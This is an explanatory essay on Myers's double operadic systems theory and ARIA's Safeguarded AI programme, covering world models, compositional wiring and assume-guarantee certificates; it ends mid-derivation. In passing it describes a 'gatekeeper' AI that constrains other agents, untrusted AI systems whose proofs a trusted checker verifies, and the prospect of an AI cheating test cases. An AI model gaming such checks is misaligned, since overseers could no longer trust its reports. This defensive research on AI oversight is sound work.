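# David Jaz Myers's case for compositional world models in verifiable AI safety

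## The argument for a formal language of world models

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals in which an AI system, or something the system produces, comes with a checkable guarantee of safety relative to a stated model of the world. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, pursues one version through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that started in mid-2024 and runs to the end of 2027. David Jaz Myers, a mathematician at Topos Research UK, works on one of its foundations, the language in which people and machines would write these world models.

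Topos Research UK is the British branch of the Topos Institute, a research institute in Berkeley that focuses on category theory, the study of mathematical structures through the maps between them. Myers leads an ARIA grant there called "Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI". According to the mathematician John Baez (2025), in *Category theorists in AI*, Myers wrote the proposal with his colleagues Sophie Libkind and Owen Lynch. Libkind says in her MATS profile, *Sophie Libkind*, that she and Myers now lead the programme's theory area. According to ARIA's page for its theory teams, *Safeguarded AI*, the grant is for a framework in which stakeholders, domain experts and "computer aides" can design an auditable model of the setting where an AI system will operate. The team has also committed to adding formal verification to the framework and developing data formats for storing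 the models.

### What a guarantee consists of

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a guarantee from three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. (In machine learning, the term usually means an AI system's internal representation of the world, which is the sense Zou (2026) discusses in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*.) For a driverless car, the world model might include the rule that stopping distance equals speed times reaction time, plus speed squared divided by twice the braking rate. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for instance that the car must stop before it reaches a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead. A verifier then establishes that the system meets the specification within the world model, much as a person can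 check a completed sudoku in a minute even if solving it took an hour.

A safety proof depends on its world model. A car travelling at 10 metres per second towards a pedestrian 20 metres away, with a reaction time of half a second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, needs 5 metres to react and 10 to brake. It stops with 5 metres to spare. On a wet road that halves the braking rate, the same car with the same software needs 25 metres and hits the pedestrian. The proof for the dry road was sound, but it doesn't apply to the wet road.

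ARIA's remedy is to verify against a whole class of models. *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the agency's April call for theory proposals, defines correctness as P_M(harm) ≤ r for every model M in the class, where r is a level of risk that society has agreed to accept. If the class covers every braking rate from 2.5 to 5, a speed limit of 8 metres per second passes, because the worst-case stopping distance is 16.8 metres. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the model must cover all future effects that matter to the specification, and should overestimate them where it cannot be exact.

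### Four premises

From here the case for a new language runs as follows.

1. A quantitative guarantee needs a mathematical account of what the system does to its surroundings.
2. Real systems mix discrete, continuous, random and neural parts, and no single existing modelling language suffices for them.
3. Models of such systems are too large to build or check whole, and many people and AI agents must contribute to them.
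4. A checker needs models with an exact meaning.

Therefore guaranteed safety needs a formal language in which people and machines can build and check world models in parts.

This chain is a reconstruction. Most of its links come from David Dalrymple and Nora Ammann, two successive directors of the programme. Myers himself states part of the third link, and his talks are relevant to the second. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* files the whole approach under "safety by construction", which is the reviewers' label rather than Myers's.

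In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, Dalrymple (2024) states that a world model is needed. A specification that mentions only an AI system's inputs and outputs can capture some useful properties, such as robustness to maliciously altered inputs, but not physical harm, because that happens in the environment. Dalrymple envisages a specification that puts an upper bound on the probability that a controller injures someone who would have been unharmed had the controller done nothing. Nobody can evaluate that last condition without a model of what would have happened otherwise.

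The obvious alternative is testing, which also yields numbers. Dalrymple and colleagues grant that a million miles of driving without intervention suggests a failure rate below one per million miles, but they point out that this estimate may stop holding once other drivers get used to driverless cars and drive more aggressively around them. On this view, testers also rely on a world model, an unwritten one in which future road conditions resemble past ones. This is a good objection to relying on testing when a guarantee has to hold after conditions change, but it is weaker for pure software. The same paper's scale for world models even ranks having no world model at the top, where the specification holds in every possible world.

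Nora Ammann gives the clearest statement of how varied real systems are in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026. She observes that they combine discrete control with continuous dynamics, deterministic computation with random environments, and conventional components with neural ones. Each tradition has its own notation. Engineers write differential equations for a power line and Markov processes for random failures, and for stocks and events they may use Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places. Ammann objects that picking one of these would limit the range of applications from the start. ARIA had already found, in its *Programme Discussion Report* (2024), that Modelica and DTDL, existing languages for "digital twins" (simulated replicas of physical systems), could not adequately express probabilistic models of real systems or keep track of successive versions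 of them, let alone hold proofs about neural controllers.

Dalrymple argues that the parts must also fit together. A lockdown changes the demand on a power grid, and a vaccine project changes the course of an epidemic, so a model of one has to connect to a model of the other. He wants what he calls a meta-ontology, a general scheme within which modellers can define lists of what the world contains as they need them, rather than a single list fixed in advance. The scheme must also represent different kinds of ignorance. A modeller who knows how often a component fails can supply a probability, but one who knows only that the braking rate lies between 2.5 and 5 can supply only that range, and a sound guarantee must then hold across all of it.

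Myers approaches this variety as a mathematician. *Towards a Foundation for General Systems Theory*, the slides for a 2025 conference talk, lists differential equations, automata, Markov decision processes, circuit diagrams and Petri nets, among others, as examples of theories of systems that one general framework should cover. The slides support the claim that such a framework is possible, but they contain no argument about AI, so the claim that safety depends on having one needs support from elsewhere.

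Myers addresses the problem of size most directly. In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) begin by observing that a system coupled together from components can be much bigger, and much harder to check, than the components are. The number of states multiplies as components are combined, so ten components with 100 states each have 1,000 states in total when checked separately, but 100 to the tenth power, or 10²⁰, joint states when checked as one system. Capucci and Myers conclude that one should divide and conquer, but they note that a component rarely behaves well in every possible environment, so each check must rest on assumptions about the neighbouring components.

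Myers takes the same outlook in the slides, where he gives general systems theory three tasks: designing complex systems, analysing how they behave, and specifying how they ought to behave. He wants each task to be done part by part. Designers would assemble modules, analysts would derive the behaviour of the whole from the behaviour of its components, and whoever checks a specification would rely on the guarantees that neighbouring components provide. Dalrymple reached a similar view through AI safety. In a comment under *A list of core AI safety problems*, he wrote that he did not expect existing model-checking methods to scale well, and that the search for proofs would need both powerful AI heuristics and a compositional framework for world models.

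The point that many people must contribute comes more from the programme than from Myers, although his grant description also makes it. Dalrymple expects AI "copilots" to draft models under the supervision of human experts, and insists that teams of people audit the models, because everything else in the guarantee depends on them. ARIA therefore required in the 2024 call that a change to one component should need only correspondingly small changes to the model of the whole and the proofs about it.

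The language needs exact meanings because Dalrymple wants untrusted AI systems to search for proofs and hand over certificates, evidence that a simple and trustworthy program can check. That program can't use common sense to resolve ambiguities in a model. Suppose a diagram of an epidemic has an arrow marked "infection". If the arrow means an average flow in a differential equation, a disease with favourable conditions always spreads. If it means a chance event, the first few patients may recover before they infect anyone. "The outbreak may end by itself" is false on the first reading and true on the second, so a certificate for it is useless until the language specifies which reading applies. Myers works to this requirement, as any mathematician would, but doesn't argue for it in the slides or in the paper with Capucci.

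Together, the premises make a strong case for formal models that people can assemble from parts. The case for one common language is weaker, since modellers could keep their separate languages and translate between them. With ten languages, however, that would take 45 two-way translators if each pair had its own, compared with only ten if each language were translated to and from a shared one. But a language broad enough for everything may also express questions that no checker can settle in practice. ARIA knowingly accepted this risk when it wrote in the call that it cared more about short descriptions than about how much computation they required.

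The argument gives no particular reason to choose category theory either, let alone the framework that Libkind and Myers set out in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025). Ammann calls the categorical foundation a "bet". Baez (2025), in *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, guesses that it was chosen because software based on general abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify. Capucci, who has his own grant in the programme, replied below the post that much of the work combines existing things, and that the innovation is mostly in doing them all at once. That modest claim is probably right, but the categorical foundation still has to prove useful in practice.

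### How the programme's aim moved

In 2024 the language was part of a more ambitious plan. Dalrymple proposed using it to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would predict the consequences of another AI agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits. Frontier models would help to build the world model, train controllers that could be proved to stay within the limits, and search for the proofs. One strand of the programme would supply the language and tools, another the machine learning, and a third the applications, such as balancing an electricity grid.

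This rested on a theory about international competition. Dalrymple modelled the competition as a simple game between two developers, and estimated that observers then expected the safe route to take 30 years of research and yield about 3% of the profit of unconstrained AI. On those terms neither side gains by cooperating. If a successful demonstration changed those expectations to roughly 13 years and 6%, cooperation would become a rational choice. The call for theory proposals described the most ambitious goal as a single composite model of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe.

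ARIA had expected to fund 10 to 16 theory projects and eventually funded 22. It planned for one lead author to combine the results into a dissertation-length definition of the languages. According to Baez, integrating the formalisms became Myers's job.

The plan changed in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now thought that many of the abilities the machine-learning strand was meant to develop would soon arrive without ARIA's help, and that the selection for the strand's next phase would more likely than not end with no winner. ARIA stopped the selection and instead broadened the toolkit to include software and hardware verification. Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall as a leading candidate for a first demonstration.

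The change also affected the theory teams. Eight days before the interview came out, Baez reported on his blog, in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), that all but a few of them had been "cut off from the main project" and could now do whatever they wanted. The main project still centred on software for programming with category theory, the framework of Libkind and Myers, and a set of example applications. Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write a 300-page account of the whole by September 2026. "Cut off" may overstate what happened, at least to the teams' funding, because an undated project list, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, shows 15 of the 22 theory grants as active, including Myers's, and seven as closed.

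By May 2026 Ammann was programme director and Dalrymple, whose views have since moved somewhat away from formal verification, had become a technical advisor. In her thesis Ammann reports that £18 million once earmarked for machine learning has gone to the tools, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims at "societal resilience", with cybersecurity first. ARIA explains this change more bluntly on its current programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, saying that events have falsified the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available. The agency has dropped a planned call for cyber-physical applications and is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure.

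The language itself remained after the pivot. Ammann wants a common substrate in which specialists can express and combine their own modelling languages. At her most ambitious, she compares it to the relational model of data that Edgar Codd published in 1970. Codd described databases as tables with a small algebra of operations on them, and his model became the basis for the query language SQL and an industry. ARIA had already made the comparison before the pivot, in March and April 2024, but Ammann now expects AI agents, rather than people, to become the language's heaviest users. The comparison remains an ambition, because the language is unfinished and Codd's model earned its standing through decades of use.

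### Which premises survive

Exact meaning matters more after the pivot. When AI agents write software faster than people can read it, a small trusted checker may be the only way to keep up. Dalrymple adds that such a checker is harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of test cases, because a proof has to cover every case.

The argument from size also still applies when agents do most of the building. Ammann pictures fleets of agents extending a model in parallel while a small human team audits the specifications and assumptions. Better provers could in principle weaken the case for working in parts by making it possible to check larger systems whole, but not by much, because each additional component with 100 states multiplies the prover's task by 100.

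The other two premises hold for the programme's long-term aims but matter less for its first demonstrations. A firewall's surroundings, chiefly the hardware it runs on and the traffic an attacker can send, are far simpler to describe than an epidemic or a power grid. Most of what a verifier must prove about a firewall concerns its inputs and outputs, and it is largely a discrete system. Ammann's own precedent is HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Under that programme, formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, years before anyone at ARIA proposed a common substrate. She notes that such work was held back because the effort of proof scaled poorly with the size of the system. Success with a firewall would therefore be good evidence for AI-assisted proof and for checking in parts,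 but only slight evidence that the world's modelling languages need a common foundation. Stronger evidence for that would require a case such as a power grid with a neural controller, which Ammann still lists among the later applications.

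## How Myers's theory describes systems built from parts

Libkind and Myers begin *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* without defining "system". People working on different problems mean different things by the word, and Libkind and Myers think they should be free to. Instead, they list questions that anyone designing a modelling language has to answer: what counts as a system, what part of it is visible to its surroundings, how systems can connect, what they form when they do, and when one system is a simplification or a part of another. They call a set of answers a systems theory, and their double operadic theory of systems (DOTS) describes what such theories have in common.

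The basic assumption of Myers's theory is that a system interacts with its environment only through its interface. Someone who connects a pump to a tank needs to know what flows through the pipe, but not how the pump works inside.

### Machines and the wiring between them

A Moore machine is a simple kind of system with a set S of states, a set I of inputs and a set O of outputs. Two functions govern it:

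- update, u: I × S → S
- readout, r: S → O

At each step the machine receives an input and moves to a new state. It exposes only the readout to its surroundings. Its interface is the pair (I, O).

A lens describes how to connect machines. It turns a machine with the inner interface (I, O) into one with an outer interface (J, P), again by two functions:

- outward, f: O → P
- inward, g: J × O → I

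Because g takes the current outputs as well as the outside input, it can feed one component's output to another. The new machine keeps the old states, but its update is u(g(j, r(s)), s) and its readout is f(r(s)). A Moore machine is itself a lens, with (S, S) as its inner interface, so wiring up a machine means composing two lenses.

Two water tanks will serve as an illustration. Half the water in each tank drains out at every step. Tank 1 holds x and receives an inflow a, so its next level is x′ = x/2 + a, and its readout is the outflow x/2. That water runs into tank 2, which holds y, so y′ = y/2 + x/2. Before anyone connects them, the tanks form one machine with two separate inputs and two outputs, o₁ = x/2 and o₂ = y/2. The pipework is the lens

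- f(o₁, o₂) = o₂
- g(a, (o₁, o₂)) = (a, o₁)

The outside inflow goes to tank 1, tank 1's outflow goes to tank 2, and only tank 2's outflow leaves the plant. If the tanks start at levels x = 8 and y = 6 and the inflow is a = 5, tank 1 loses 4 and gains 5 while tank 2 loses 3 and gains 4. The levels become (9, 7), then (9.5, 8) after another step. The lens doesn't depend on how a tank drains, so an engineer can replace the model of either tank with a better one and keep the pipework, provided the interface stays the same.

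Libkind and Myers use almost the same lens to join two counters, each of which flips between 0 and 1 when it receives a 1 and keeps its value when it receives a 0. The first counter's output feeds the second, and together they count to four in binary as long as the outside input stays at 1. If the input drops to 0 when the first counter shows 1, the second keeps flipping and the count goes wrong. This fault is hard to see in a wiring picture but easy to find in the formula for g. A lens that sends the second counter the product of the outside input and the first counter's output fixes it.

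### Comparing one system with another

Wiring alone gives no way to state that one model simplifies another. For that DOTS has maps of systems. A map from one Moore machine to another consists of a function s between their states, a function h that translates outputs, and a function k that translates inputs, using the current output if necessary. It must satisfy two equations:

- r₂(s(x)) = h(r₁(x))
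- s(u₁(i, x)) = u₂(k(i, r₁(x)), s(x))

The first condition is that the machines' outputs agree after translation. The second condition is that updating the first machine and then translating its state gives the same result as translating the state first and then updating the second machine.

Suppose a more detailed model splits tank 1 into halves that hold p and q, with p′ = p/2 + a and q′ = q/2, and a joint outflow of (p + q)/2. Adding the halves is a map to the simpler model, because p′ + q′ = (p + q)/2 + a, which is the rule for x. With a = 5 the two models run in step:

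| Step | p | q | p + q | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Some simplifications fail the test. Suppose the second half kept three quarters of its water at each step. A total of 8 would then become 9.5 if it were split as (6, 2) but 10.5 if it were split as (2, 6), so no rule for x alone could give the next total.

A behaviour of a system is also a map. Lynch, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories*, describe a clock as a Moore machine whose states are the counting numbers, whose readout is the state, and whose only input adds one. A map from the clock into the tank plant picks an inflow and a pair of levels for every tick, and the two equations require the levels to follow the tanks' rules. The run (8, 6), (9, 7), (9.5, 8) and so on, with a constant inflow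 of 5, is one such map. A map from the clock to the split tank, followed by the map that adds p and q, is therefore a behaviour of the simple tank, and this needs no further check.

A behaviour contains more than an observer can see. Libkind and Myers give the example of a four-state counter that displays only whether its state is odd or even. Two different maps from the clock produce the same alternating display, because the counter can start from either of its two even states.

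A comparison between two models also has to hold after they are wired into a larger system. Suppose an analyst has shown that adding p and q maps the split tank to the simpler model of tank 1. In DOTS, this result carries over to the whole plant without a new proof. Connecting the split tank to tank 2 with the same lens gives a model with states (p, q, y), and sending (p, q, y) to (p + q, y) is a map to the two-tank model.

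### The structure and its recipes

The double category is a mathematical structure with two directions of this kind. It has objects, two sorts of arrow between them, and squares that record when arrows of the two sorts are compatible. In DOTS, the objects are interfaces, the "loose" arrows are interactions, such as lenses, and the "tight" arrows are maps of interfaces, such as the pair h and k. The systems and their maps form what Libkind and Myers call a module of systems. The term comes from algebra, where numbers act on vectors by scaling them. Similarly, an interaction acts on a system to give another system.

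Earlier categorical theories each covered only part of this. One tradition used operads, which are collections of operations that each combine several things into one. It could describe wiring but not maps between systems. John Baez and colleagues added maps in 2017, but only between systems with the same interface, which excludes the map from a clock into a tank. Kenny Courser's 2020 thesis allowed the interface to change, but Libkind and Myers object that his approach hides the wiring patterns and assumes that every interface divides into inputs and outputs.

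Loose arrows are called loose because they compose only up to relabelling. Joining three things in one order may give states of the form ((a, b), c), and in another order (a, (b, c)). These have the same content but are not literally equal, and Myers's early papers treated them as if they were. Libkind and Myers later repaired this mistake. Lambert, Myers and Patterson (2026) acknowledge it in *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* and develop a second repair, which they conjecture is equivalent to the first. None of this affects the tanks, but it matters to anyone writing a proof checker, which has to keep track of every relabelling. It also means that the foundations were still under revision in July 2026.

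Constructing a module of systems by hand for every modelling language would be laborious, so Libkind and Myers look for what they call doctrines, which are recipes for turning a small amount of data into a module of systems. In the doctrine for generalised Moore machines, the modeller specifies what counts as a state space and what counts as a change of state. If a change is the next state, the recipe gives ordinary Moore machines. If it is a velocity, the recipe gives differential equations, and if it is a probability distribution over next states, it gives Markov decision processes. In his conference slides, Myers compares this with logic, where a doctrine is a general kind of theory, a theory has models, and a model has elements. Likewise, a theory of systems has systems, and a system has behaviours.

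Open Petri nets come from a second doctrine, "port-plugging", in which systems are joined by gluing their ports together. A Petri net has a set of species and a set of transitions, each of which uses up some species and produces others. An open net also has ports, each attached to one species. In the paper's example, one net contains an infection, which turns a susceptible and an infected person into two infected people, and another contains a recovery, which turns an infected person into a recovered one. Gluing the two "infected" ports together produces the standard SIR model of an epidemic. A map of systems can merge "recovered" with "susceptible", which gives a model of a disease without immunity, and another can embed the SIR model in a larger one where some patients die. These nets have no rates or probabilities, so the "infection" transition remains ambiguous until somebody translates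 the net into equations or a random process.

### Interoperability or a shared vocabulary

The second premise was that no single existing language suffices for real systems. By itself, DOTS gives users of different languages little more than a shared vocabulary. A tank has an input and an output, while a Petri net's ports have no direction, and knowing that both theories are modules doesn't connect them. Somebody has to construct a translation, and DOTS adds the precise condition that the translation should respect wiring and maps.

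The Euler method, the simplest way of turning a differential equation into a step-by-step calculation, meets this condition. If water enters a tank at rate a and drains at half the current level, then dx/dt = a − x/2, and an Euler step of length 1 gives x + a − x/2, which simplifies to Tank 1's rule, x/2 + a. A modeller can discretise each tank and then connect them, or connect the equations and then discretise, and get the same model. The model is still approximate. From x = 8 with a = 5, the exact solution reaches about 8.79 after one unit of time, while the Euler step gives 9. A proof about the discrete tank needs a separate error bound before it applies to the continuous one.

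Behaviours offer a more general way to connect languages. Lynch and colleagues explain that, given a suitable clock, one can translate a whole theory into a "behavioural" one, in which a system is the set of its possible histories. Systems then combine by keeping only the histories that agree on whatever they share. Two languages that both translate into this form can interoperate, but their histories must run on compatible clocks, and a set of infinite histories is poorly suited as input to a checker.

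ARIA is also pursuing a more direct answer by investing in one hybrid language, stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets, as it announced in a notebook post of September 2026. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed these nets at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory in the early 2000s to estimate the risk of mid-air collisions, which are too rare to measure by testing. Tokens in the nets carry data that change according to differential equations, with or without random noise, and transitions fire after random delays.

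The post builds a model of nitrogen deliveries one feature at a time. A plain Petri net is enough to reveal a deadlock. If the supplier sends a tanker only after the customer has drawn 8 units, and enough nitrogen boils off before then, the tank runs dry and no tanker ever comes. The model needs random delays to estimate how often a tank runs dry, and continuous equations to show how pressure builds in a nearly full tank until the relief valve opens.

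This weakens the second premise. An existing language already covers discrete, continuous and random behaviour for ARIA's intended physical systems, although the delivery model uses a fixed reordering rule rather than the neural controller ARIA eventually wants. DOTS could still be useful. *Composing “flavoured” Petri nets* (Myers, 2025) presents a doctrine for several varieties of Petri net. If it extends to ARIA's hybrid nets, modellers could connect them, simplify them and compare the simple versions with the detailed ones. That is a better argument for the framework than a shortage of expressive languages.

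### Clocks and chance

The tanks share a clock, since both update at every step, but two computers that exchange messages over a network generally don't. David Corfield, an independent researcher funded by ARIA, raised this difficulty in the online discussion *On composing morphisms of directed wiring diagrams* (Chaudhuri, 2026). He said that the modules in the DOTS paper work well when time is global, but that algebras of double operads work better when each part has its own clock and modellers must also say how the clocks combine. Those structures give DOTS its name, but Libkind and Myers used modules instead to make the constructions easier, and left the formal comparison for later. The difficulty matters for the programme's first demonstrations because software that runs on several machines is often asynchronous.

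Wang (2025), in *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory*, observes that the notion of a trajectory in Myers's earlier work ran into problems for random systems, and asks that a trajectory determine how states at different times are related, as well as the probabilities at each time. The distinction is important for safety. For example, a valve might be closed with probability 1/2 at every step. The probability that it stays closed for ten steps is 1/2 if its position is set randomly once and then stays fixed, but 1/1,024 if its position is set independently at each step.

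Wang's solution tracks the sources of randomness explicitly. To combine two components, it assumes they are independent given what passes between them. This is reasonable for two tanks joined by a pipe, but wrong for two pumps that fail in the same heatwave, unless the model includes the heat.

Lynch and colleagues use a different clock to solve the problem for random machines. The ordinary clock can only pick out behaviours in which nothing random happens. Their clock also carries random information that grows with every tick, much as a simulation draws a new random number at each step. They prove that maps from this clock are exactly the random processes that obey the machine's rules. The wiring must still be deterministic. For nondeterministic machines, where several next states are possible but have no probabilities, they propose a definition of a behaviour. They know of no established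 definition to compare it with, and they leave readers to judge whether it is useful.

Two cases remain on their list of future work, and in both the theory is behind the programme it is meant to support. The first is random systems in continuous time, for which they write that the foundations are "not yet in place". ARIA's hybrid nets use such systems. The second is imprecise probability, which mixes chance with ignorance. A guarantee that must hold for a whole range of braking rates needs something like this, and Wang's construction can represent some of it.

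### Large models and many authors

The third premise was that people must build and check large models piece by piece. DOTS gives good support for building them this way. Contributors need only agree on interfaces, and a map of systems can certify that one person's simplified tank model can stand in for another's detailed one. But if a new tank model also outputs temperature, the interface changes and someone must revise the wiring.

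Checking a large plant is harder than describing it. A short wiring diagram doesn't reduce the number of joint states, and facts about the parts don't always combine into facts about the whole. Starting from levels of 8 and 6 with nothing flowing in, tank 1 on its own could fall to 4 in one step, and tank 2 on its own could fall to 3. When they are connected, both drops can't happen, because tank 1 always sends 4 units into tank 2, which brings it to 7. Corfield (2025) notes in *Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory* that the mathematics can at least register such failures. A translation that only partly respects wiring, which category theorists call "lax", shows how far the whole differs from what you would predict from its parts.

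CatColab is the most visible attempt to let many people build models together. The Topos Institute began work on this web application in 2024, aiming to let anyone "from citizen to scientist" contribute knowledge in a language they find comfortable. Like DOTS, CatColab uses double categories. In CatColab, a small double category defines the language a model is written in, whereas in DOTS the double category consists of the interfaces and their wiring.

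CatColab is therefore not an implementation of DOTS. In the discussion Chaudhuri started, Baez said that CatColab seems to solve many problems his epidemiology group had with earlier software, but that its compatibility with DOTS as software, not just as mathematics, was an open question. Evan Patterson, who develops CatColab, said there in March 2026 that he didn't know the DOTS paper in detail, though he has since published with Myers on the mathematics behind it. In 2025, Wang called the use of such modelling for safer AI "still hypothetical".

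The planned 300-page account of the theory was due in September 2026, and in July Dalrymple still expected it then. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he described the theory as the one needed for large world models that operate at several scales and combine every type of mathematical modelling. On 9 September, ARIA's notebook index listed posts on hybrid nets, supply chains and alifib, an experimental proof assistant whose programs are diagrams, but it did not list the account. No public copy appears to have come out by early December. The nearest available outline is the future work that Libkind and Myers announced in 2025, which includes a general theory of clocks and a treatment of assume-guarantee reasoning. For now, readers have the research papers and an unpublished book by Myers.

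Dalrymple said in the same interview that the programme's work on world models was still all theory, and that coding was only just beginning. He expected useful software at the end of 2027, when the programme's funding runs out.

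## How a safety specification is checked part by part

Wiring diagrams let engineers build a plant from parts, but proving facts about the parts doesn't automatically prove facts about the plant. In an April 2026 paper, Capucci and Myers give conditions under which it does. They use assume-guarantee reasoning, a method computer scientists have used since the 1980s. Each component gets a contract, which says that its outputs will meet a stated guarantee as long as its inputs meet a stated assumption. Capucci and Myers set out the method for generalised Moore machines, including partially observable Markov decision processes (random systems whose state an observer sees only in part).

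### Certifying one machine

A certificate for a Moore machine with update u and readout r uses three conditions: Safe for its states, Permitted for its inputs and Promised for its outputs. They must pass two tests:

- If Safe(s) and Permitted(i), then Safe(u(i, s)).
- If Safe(s), then Promised(r(s)).

The first test requires every permitted input to lead from any safe state to a safe state. By induction, a machine that starts in a safe state and receives only permitted inputs stays safe forever. The second test ensures that the machine's outputs then always satisfy the promise. A checker only has to examine single steps, however long the machine runs.

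Tank 1 from the earlier example loses half its level x at each step and gains an inflow a. Suppose the specification is that it never holds more than 10 units. The certificate defines a level as safe if it is at most 10, permits inflows of at most 5, and guarantees an outflow of at most 5. From a safe level, at most 5 units remain in the tank and at most 5 arrive, so the next level is at most 10. The outflow is half the level, so it is at most 5. If the certificate permitted an inflow of 6, it would fail, because a tank at 10 could rise to 11.

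The assumption may also depend on the machine's current output. If the outflow is o, then o units also stay in the tank, so any inflow up to 10 − o is safe. At a level of 8, the outflow is 4, so the tank could accept 6 units rather than 5. But whoever controls the inflow can use this more permissive contract only if they can see the outflow.

### Two rules for reusing certificates

Capucci and Myers call their first rule COMP: certified parts in a certified wiring make a certified whole. The wiring, a lens with outward map f and inward map g, needs its own certificate, which compares the contracts on its inner side with the contract for the whole:

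- If the parts' outputs are as promised and the outside input is permitted, then g delivers permitted inputs to the parts.
- If the parts' outputs are as promised, then f produces an output that keeps the promise of the whole.

This is easy for the two tanks because tank 2 follows the same rule as tank 1 and so has the same certificate: its level stays at or below 10 if its inflow is at most 5. Its inflow is tank 1's outflow, which tank 1's certificate limits to 5. The plant therefore keeps both levels at or below 10 and releases at most 5, provided that the outside inflow is at most 5 and both tanks start at safe levels. If the outside inflow can reach 6, an engineer can raise the limits to 12 for the levels and 6 for the flows, but has to do so for both tanks, because tank 1 may now send 6 units to tank 2.

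The rule also covers loops, where each of two components relies on the other. A Moore machine's output depends only on its present state, so if both components are in safe states, both produce good outputs. Each output is a permitted input for the other component, so both components are in safe states at the next step. Each guarantee depends only on ones already established, so the reasoning is not circular.

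A checker goes through each component's states with their permitted inputs, and then the connections between components, but never the joint states. The third premise requires this reduction in checking, which depends on somebody having found suitable contracts.

The second rule, SUBST, lets a certificate for a simplified model carry back to the detailed one. The split tank holds p and q in its two halves, and adding them gives a map of systems to the simple tank. Translating the simple certificate along that map turns "x is at most 10" into "p + q is at most 10". This needs no new proof because of the update condition on maps. The translated condition limits only the total. A limit of 5 on each half would fail, since an inflow of 5 takes a first half holding 5 units to 7.5.

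A run of the plant is a map from a clock into the plant, so by SUBST the plant's certificate covers every run that starts at safe levels and has inflows of at most 5. A certificate for a single run doesn't extend to the plant, because showing that one run is safe doesn't show that the others are.

Both rules come from one construction. Certified machines themselves form a module of systems, acted on by certified wirings, and forgetting the certificates gives back the original machines and wirings. Anyone who sets up a new kind of machine in the right form therefore gets both rules without proving them again. Myers outlined such modules in a talk, *A double operadic approach to assume-guarantee reasoning* (2025), eleven months before the paper.

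### What separate contracts miss

An example that is not in the paper shows a limit of the method. A tank at level s receives c units and loses 1 at each step, so s′ = s + c − 1. A controller reads the level and sets the next c to 2 if s is at most 4, to 1 if s is 5, and to 0 if s is at least 6. From s = 4 and c = 1, the system repeats six steps:

| Step | Level s | Inflow c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
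| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 |

The level always stays between 4 and 6, but no pair of separate contracts proves that it has any upper limit. The tank's contract has to count level 6 as safe and permit an inflow of 2, since both occur. An inflow of 2 raises the level from 6 to 7, so 7 must also count as safe, then 8, and so on. The level is never actually 6 while the inflow is 2, but neither contract can express this because it is a fact about both components together. Letting the tank's assumption depend on its level doesn't help, because the controller's separate guarantee is only that c is 0, 1 or 2.

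*Model Checking in Bits and Pieces* (2013) demonstrates this difficulty with a small program that stops two processes from using a shared resource at once. The best separate conditions that the method can compute for the processes are "true", which excludes nothing. The classic remedy is to add an auxiliary variable that both conditions can include, here a record of which process last used the resource. A shared counter for the six steps of the cycle would do the same for the tank and its controller.

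Engineers can also certify the tank and controller together, with the six pairs in the table as the safe states. The rest of the plant can then rely on the guarantee that the level is between 4 and 6. The method still works, but it saves less work because the checker has to consider joint states. If everything in a plant is tightly coupled, the smallest component with a useful contract could be most of the plant.

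Finding contracts is a search problem, and Capucci and Myers leave practical implementation for later. Others have automated parts of the search. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that gives each component a contract, then looks for a local condition that the component's steps preserve and that is strong enough to prove the contract. Together, the local conditions form a proof for the whole system. The evidence is modest, but in two case studies this could be more efficient than searching for one global condition, and the local conditions showed more clearly what each part contributed to safety. Dalrymple wants to delegate this kind of search to untrusted AI systems.

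C. B. Aberlé has a framework, closer to Myers's mathematics, in which programs and the proofs that they meet their specifications compose along wiring diagrams. According to the abstract in *Accepted papers and talks* (2026), the list for the applied category theory conference ACT 2026, Aberlé has formalised the whole framework in the proof assistant Agda. It is a proof of concept for programs rather than tanks, which suits the programme's turn towards software.

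### Stability and slack

Engineers often want to know whether a system governed by a differential equation settles back to equilibrium after a disturbance. They can prove that it does, without solving the equation, by finding a Lyapunov function. This function gives each state a number, much like stored energy, that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If the number falls whenever it is large compared with the input, the state returns close to the equilibrium, and how close depends on the size of the input.

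Take x′ = −x + a, where x′ now means the rate of change of x. The function V = x²/2 changes at the rate x·x′ = −x² + ax. Since ax is never more than x²/2 + a²/2,

V′ ≤ −V + a²/2.

With no input, V decays exponentially. If a stays between −1 and 1, V falls towards 1/2 or less, so x ends up close to the range from −1 to 1. Capucci and Myers treat this as a contract with numbers in place of yes-or-no conditions. The assumption is a²/2, which measures how strongly the surroundings act on the system, and the guarantee is x²/2, which measures how strongly x acts on the next part.

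Now feed x into a second system, y′ = −y + x, with the function W = y²/2. The same calculation gives W′ ≤ −W + x²/2, which is −W + V. Adding the two inequalities gives

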